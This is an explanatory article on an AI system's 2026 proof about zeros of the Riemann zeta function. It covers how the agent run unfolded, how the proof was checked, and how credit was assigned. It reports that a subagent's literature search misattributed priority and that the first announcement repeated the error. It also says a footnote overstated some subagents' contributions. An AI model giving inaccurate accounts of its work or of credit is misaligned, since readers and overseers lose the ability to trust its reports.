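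The first stage mostly combined existing ideas. It counted the matrix's positive directions, where Bombieri had counted the negative ones, and applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which students learn in a first linear algebra course. For the batch of 1,200 zeros, this guarantees at least 1,200² ÷ 1,600 = 900 positive directions. Each pair of zeros off the line supplies only one, so at most 300 pairs can be off the line and at least 600 zeros, or 50%, must be on it. The best test function raises this to 50.66%.

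The first stage alone would have broken the record by about 9 points. The second stage replaced Cauchy–Schwarz with the rank inequality and added another 16.6 points, nearly two thirds of the total gain. The rank inequality counts multiple zeros and off-line pairs more heavily than Cauchy–Schwarz does, so it allows fewer of them.

"Combined existing results" is therefore a good description of the first stage but an incomplete one of the whole. Anthropic's post used roughly that description, saying that "combining the results" of the four authors with Bombieri's work was enough to pass the old record. The inequality, which was responsible for most of the gain, appears only in the technical paragraph that follows, where Claude "simply writes down" a bound on the rank.

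The inequality is not deep, and its proof takes about half a page. Claude said only that it knew of no earlier work that used the rank and the positive directions together with Montgomery's total, which is a narrower claim than saying it had invented a new kind of mathematics. Ye's argument that the theorem was within reach in 2000 needs qualifying, because Ye's proof still relies on a short counting inequality to join the two older ingredients.

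How much credit a short step deserves depends partly on who had already looked for it. Goldston has worked on Montgomery's method since at least the 1980s, Aryan had been thinking about the unconditional version for nine years, and the question had appeared in print. These people had the tools and a strong reason to use them. Aryan, who had more reason than most to play down the final step, calls the result a "breakthrough" and refers to the move from numbers to vectors as "Claude's key idea". Maynard's early impression was also that the problem had received a new idea. The idea was small, but it had a large effect because so much of the groundwork was already in place.

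### How the credits changed

The first version of Claude's paper, dated 10 August, cited Aryan, but mostly in parentheses after "see also". Its abstract attributed the analytic inputs to the four authors and to Goldston and Suriajaya. The acknowledgments credited the four, with Goldston and Suriajaya's papers, with having "supplied every analytic ingredient the argument uses".

| | First version | Revised version |
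|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | The four authors, then Goldston and Suriajaya | Aryan, then the four authors |
| Acknowledgments | The four "supplied every analytic ingredient" | Aryan "first proved" the identity and the four extended it |
| Anthropic's post | The four authors and Bombieri | Aryan, then the four authors, and Bombieri |

Anthropic's note on the revised post mentioned only a clearer proof and "additional historical context", although that context corrected the post's account of who was first.

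Alpöge and Furman's longer version of 21 August gives more detail. In an appendix, Claude explains that a subagent searching the literature had attributed the unconditional identity to the four authors, that Aryan had priority for the case used in the proof, and that the attribution "has been corrected accordingly". So the error began in the subagent's literature search, and the people who prepared the announcement missed it. Neither the appendix nor the note on the post identifies who spotted it. It may have been Aryan or one of the outside readers, but there is no good evidence for either.

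Another correction may be needed. If Murty and Zaharescu's theorem of 2000, which Ye relied on, covers the identity Claude used, then "first proved" is wrong by about two decades. The reference list of the 21 August version doesn't include their paper.

An error in the credits of a company's announcement can spread to several languages in a day, but news outlets were unlikely to report the later correction to the post. 凤凰网 published its breakthrough article on the morning of 11 August with the original list of four names and Bombieri, so its readers did not learn about Aryan.

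### Bounded gaps between primes

Das's comparison with Zhang's 2013 theorem on prime gaps is more useful for explaining how the two results came about than for ranking them. In both cases, specialists had built most of a proof and publicly identified the missing part, which an outsider then supplied. Goldston was involved in the background to both. In 2005 he, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that infinitely many pairs of primes would lie within some fixed distance of each other if primes were spread slightly more evenly among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 than anyone could prove. Zhang proved enough of that statement to finish the argument.

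However, the missing parts were very different. Zhang had to prove something new about the primes, which took long and technical work. Claude used nothing about primes that Montgomery hadn't used in 1973, but found a better way to interpret the same total. Claude's step is therefore easier to check and teach, but it gave other number theorists no new information about primes.

Zhang's theorem also opened a subject in which much progress was immediately possible, while Claude's came close to exhausting what could be proved from the same information. Within about a year of Zhang's announcement, Maynard and others had reduced the distance from 70 million to 246. The small improvements that appeared in August after Claude's theorem moved the bound by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the method's ceiling of roughly 68.2% left room for less than one point. On this evidence, Zhang's theorem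 was the bigger event for number theory, which is consistent with Das's wording.

### Later papers on the bound

Mathematicians took up the theorem quickly, and several did more than simplify the proof. By 21 August, Eric Easley and Schrittwieser, both at Anthropic, had computed what the method gives on average over a large family of Dirichlet *L*-functions. Averaging lets the calculation use more primes, with λ as high as 3/2, which raises the proportion to 81.1%. The paper omits the details of this extension, and the Lean proof does not cover it.

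In September, *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) applied the idea to short ranges of heights. Claude's theorem concerns all the zeros between *T* and 2*T*, and in principle the third it leaves unaccounted for could have been bunched together. The new paper shows that, once *T* is large enough, more than 41.9% of the zeros between *T* and *T* + *T*^(3/4) are simple and on the line. That share equals the old record for all zeros, but it holds over much shorter ranges. At *T* = 10¹², the range is a thousandth of the height.

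Other papers made small gains on related quantities. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* improved Claude's bound on distinct zeros by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In October, *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raised the bound for zeros that are simple, on the line or both from Lamzouri's 88.76% to more than 88.88%. Zaharescu, one of its authors, had shared the record that Claude broke.

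Aryan's October paper is the most interesting of these because it suggests a way past the method's limit. Montgomery's total is built from the real part of a certain sum over primes, and Aryan found a matching formula for the imaginary part. The real part misses some of the ways positive and negative directions can line up. The imaginary part is sensitive to sign, so Aryan thinks it might restrict clusters more tightly, though he did not try to use this to improve the percentage.

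The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November showed that every zero is on the critical line, which made the bound of 8/9 trivial. It also led to a better figure than Claude's for the derivative of ξ, because Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat had already shown that 88.25% of the derivative's zeros are simple if the hypothesis holds. The short-range theorem still gives information about simple zeros that does not follow from the hypothesis alone. But most of the numbers that people worked out between August and November were out of date within weeks of publication.

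## Who did the work and who checked it

On the morning of 4 August 2026, a subagent produced the inequality behind most of Claude's gain, about three hours after another instance of Claude had set it to work. No human wrote the subagent's instructions or sent it a message, but a human had asked for the number it reached. Anthropic's post omits that request.

Nearly all the evidence about the run comes from Anthropic or from Claude itself. Claude described the run in an appendix to the first version of its paper. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is a longer account that Claude compiled from the logs, with no human editing. The annotated transcripts that Anthropic published are the best source, because they reproduce the instructions and many of the messages word for word. In a few places they contradict the two tidier accounts.

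### From 650 failed ideas to two thirds

The first session took place about ten days before the second and used around a thousand short-lived agents. Claude tried 650 ideas and saved a file of 106 that had passed its own screening.

Around 00:00 UTC on 3 August, Jarred Sumner, the employee who had set the task, told Claude to resume and to take "a big leap of faith". Claude read the file and replied that none of the 106 ideas was even a partial proof. Some were known theorems, and others restated the Riemann hypothesis. "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," it wrote. After more urging, it agreed to search again and to report honestly whatever survived.

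The instance talking to Sumner, which Anthropic calls the coordinator, did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote instructions for subagents, read their final reports and decided what to try next. In the first half hour it planned thirteen approaches to the hypothesis, including three developed from Sumner's suggestions. His interruption cancelled two, and none of the others brought a proof closer.

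Sumner then asked which steps would help. The coordinator gave him a ladder of six steps, and he replied, "Let's do all rungs now." One of the resulting subagents, R4, tried to build a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. It found that a quantity that needed to be positive was often negative. The coordinator told Sumner about this but didn't act on it for twelve hours.

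That evening Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator used R4's obstacle to set E2 the task of putting an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting negative directions. By about 1 a.m. E2 had instead produced its argument for one half.

The morning after a night of checks, Sumner asked the coordinator to guess his next request. It guessed that he would want two thirds, and three minutes later he typed "Push it to ⅔".

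The coordinator tried two approaches. One subagent looked for a better test function but reached only 50.66%. The other, E2-pairs, studied the pairs of zeros off the critical line. The coordinator's instructions to E2-pairs recommended a different method from the one that worked. While writing them, the coordinator had tried a version of the crucial algebra and dropped it as too weak. E2-pairs went silent for 91 minutes, ran about an hour of experiments, and by 11:37 was testing the new inequality on random matrices.

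The subagent saved a five-line proof, and four minutes later a server error stopped it. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the subagent, which reported two thirds at 12:14, less than fifteen hours after E2 started.

The theorem was still unfinished. E2-pairs thought its method could guarantee only that a third of the zeros were both simple and on the line. Other instances of Claude read a draft of the paper and noticed that the same inequality also gave two thirds for these zeros. The announced 67.2% also required the better test function from the subagent that had stalled at 50.66%.

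The second session lasted 54 hours. The final draft was ready after about 38 hours, which fits the "day and a half" in Anthropic's post. The two sessions together produced 31 million output tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates.

### What the 60 subagents did

Anthropic grouped the second session's subagents by role in a footnote to the post, and Claude used narrower categories in the longer account. The totals match, but some of the descriptions differ.

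| Number | Role according to the post | Role according to the longer account |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developed the key ideas | E2 and E2-pairs |
| 13 | Contributed ideas to those two | Six did work useful to the paper, seven produced other results |
| 30 | Tried to develop new ideas and failed | Attempts at progress on the hypothesis, two of which never ran |
| 13 | Checked arguments | Eight checked this theorem, five checked other claims |
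| 2 | Helped to write the paper | One wrote it, one searched the literature |

The footnote overstates the role of the thirteen "contributors". Only three of them wrote reports that were on E2's reading list, and only R4's report gave E2 a starting point. The other ten worked on extensions of the result or on separate questions, such as a small correction to a published table about zeros off the line.

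### How reporters described the run

Howlett wrote in Scientific American that Claude tried 650 ideas and delegated the vetting of each approach to 60 subagents. This merges the two sessions, since Claude had finished with the 650 ideas before it launched any of the 60 subagents. Only 13 of the 60 vetted anything. Howlett also wrote that "a team at Anthropic" prompted Claude, but the company's post mentions one employee.

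He also wrote that Claude "quickly gave up" on the hypothesis and "turned to a similar-sounding question". But half of the subagents in the second session worked on the hypothesis, and E2 started about 21 hours in, so Claude didn't give up quickly. "Turned to" also suggests that Claude decided to work on something easier. In the appendix, Claude titled this part of the story "The accident" and said the line of work was not aimed at proportions of zeros. TechSpot came closer to that account, writing that Claude produced the result "in trying to solve the problem".

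But the appendix exaggerates in the other direction. The coordinator's instructions to E2, which Anthropic printed in full, include the question "can the negative-index route REPRODUCE a positive-proportion result?" and add that this would be very valuable even with a worse constant than the record. A theorem about the share of zeros on the line was therefore among E2's goals from the start, if only as a possible bonus, though nobody had planned the method.

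By the next morning the target was deliberate too, since Sumner had asked for exactly the two thirds that E2-pairs delivered. "Turned to" is a fair description of that morning. Sutherland's contrast with problems people feed to an AI needs a small qualification, because a human did give Claude the final target, though only after Claude had found the question and named the number.

Ye's wording suggests that Alpöge and Furman used Claude as a tool, while Pearce-Crump says Claude worked autonomously. Pearce-Crump's description is closer to the truth. According to the same record, Alpöge and Furman studied the argument only after the session had produced it, and if anyone was using Claude during the session, it was Sumner.

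### Whether the encouragement helped

According to Anthropic, messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself" seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Howlett repeated that the humans did little more than encourage it. There is some support for this account. Claude at first declined to take the leap of faith, and it made its first attempts at the problem only after Sumner pressed it. Claude wrote in the appendix that encouragement "licensed breadth" but was no substitute for verification.

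However, none of those first attacks worked. In the messages that led to the theorem, Sumner asked for more work and didn't mention belief. R4 followed "Let's do all rungs now", E2 followed the request for more ideas, and E2-pairs followed "Push it to ⅔". Neither E2 nor E2-pairs saw anything Sumner wrote, so any effect he had on them came through the coordinator's decisions about what to launch.

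That makes "keep going" look more useful than "believe in yourself", though this is a guess from a single run, and Claude called its own advice on prompting "a sample of one". Anthropic reported no comparison session with neutral prompts, and the second session differed from the first in much more than tone.

The longer account describes Sumner's part in this stretch as "thin in content and decisive in direction". That seems about right, because his mathematical suggestions led nowhere, but he kept the search going after a long run of failures and then set the target that led to the final number. The acknowledgments in the first paper are warmer and call him "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author".

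Claude's scepticism was useful too. When Sumner took a string of similar failures as a sign of progress, the coordinator told him that finding the obstacle was different from finding a way past it. Later, when E2 reported one half, the coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and named two places where it expected the argument to break. Both guesses were mistaken, but they determined what the first referees looked for. A less sceptical model might well have announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that night.

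### Checks by other instances of Claude

The coordinator launched three referees within ten minutes of E2's report. It forbade them to read one another's work and gave each a different step to attack. Five more checks of the theorem followed over the next day.

| Checker | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A | See whether zeros outside the chosen range distort the count | They don't, but the write-up had a false premise, for which A proposed a repair |
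| Referee B | Look for a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis in the calculation with primes | Found none |
| Referee C | Check the linear algebra, and run the argument on functions known to have zeros off the line | The algebra held, and the argument never claimed too many zeros on the line |
| Referee D | Settle the remaining technical gaps | Made A's repair rigorous |
| Re-derivation | Prove the estimate from primes again without seeing E2's proof | Succeeded |
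| Cold reader | Judge the draft on one half with no other information | Accept after minor revision, with a further expert reading |
| Referee X | Attack the new inequality and its use | At least 99% confident in the inequality, about 40% in the theorem |
| Referee Y | Prove the inequality from its bare statement | Did so in under two minutes, and was 93% confident that two thirds followed |

X and Y disagreed less than their percentages suggest, because Y assumed that the analysis behind the one-half result was correct and X did not. X had doubts about the estimates from primes, on which both results depend.

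All of these referees were the same model as the author, so they could share its blind spots. Even so, referee A, referee B and the re-derivation each separately exposed the same false premise, and later readers extended the theorem to simple zeros. The internal checks were weaker on history. The subagents downloaded 54 papers to see whether someone had already found the result, but the literature search still got the order of credit wrong.

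The coordinator's verdict on the final draft was still "The next reader should be a person," and it recorded the theorem as a candidate that needed a human expert to check it.

### The human readers

Alpöge and Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, were the first people to study the argument closely. In a note on the first page of the revised paper, Claude credits them with "an independent re-derivation of the argument", which is a stronger check than reading a proof and finding no mistake. Their check was independent of Claude, though it was still done within Anthropic.

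The outside readers were Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, whom Claude thanked for reading the manuscript carefully and commenting on it. They had at most six days to read the two-thirds result, because no draft containing it could have existed before midday on 4 August and Anthropic announced it on 10 August. That is little time for a paper of more than thirty pages, but the central argument is short, and few people were more likely than these two to spot a mistake in it. Goldston had been publishing on the obstacle that the argument removes.

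### What the Lean proof settles

Claude also worked with another employee, Eric Easley, on a Lean version of the proof. This matters more for correctness than all the human readers combined, because a referee can miss a gap, while Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

The formal version in Lean also addresses the doubts that referees B and X had been asked to pursue. A hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis would have to appear in Lean as an extra condition in the theorem or as an extra axiom. Claude reports that the theorems have no such conditions and rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The formal version also proves the estimates from primes, including Weil's explicit formula, and contains no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step.

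People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. That is fairly easy here because the definitions are only a few lines long and use the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof also passes comparator, a standard tool for checking a Lean proof against a separate statement of the theorem.

A Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify every claim in the paper about it. The formal proof that five sixths of the zeros are distinct differs slightly from the one in the first version of the paper, so it doesn't certify every detail of the printed argument.

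Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, important or correctly credited. It would have accepted this proof even if Claude had copied every line from a paper published in 2000, and it accepts proofs of trivial facts by the same rules. The formal proof was already complete while Anthropic's post still left out Aryan. The only checks on novelty, importance and credit were people and a literature search, and the mistakes were in these areas.

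### "Validated" by the mathematical community

On 11 August, Elpidis wrote on Techgear.gr that the mathematical community had validated the result. He was right if he meant that the theorem was correct, and the Lean proof was better evidence of that than agreement among mathematicians would have been.

Elpidis's phrase "the mathematical community" is harder to defend, because four named mathematicians had examined the paper by then and two of them worked for Anthropic. Anthropic used the word "validated" only for its own two and wrote that Conrey and Goldston had "examined" the paper. Elpidis may have combined the two sentences, since they are in the same paragraph of Anthropic's post. His wording would have been fair by early September, when Lamzouri had worked through the theorem and published his own proof.
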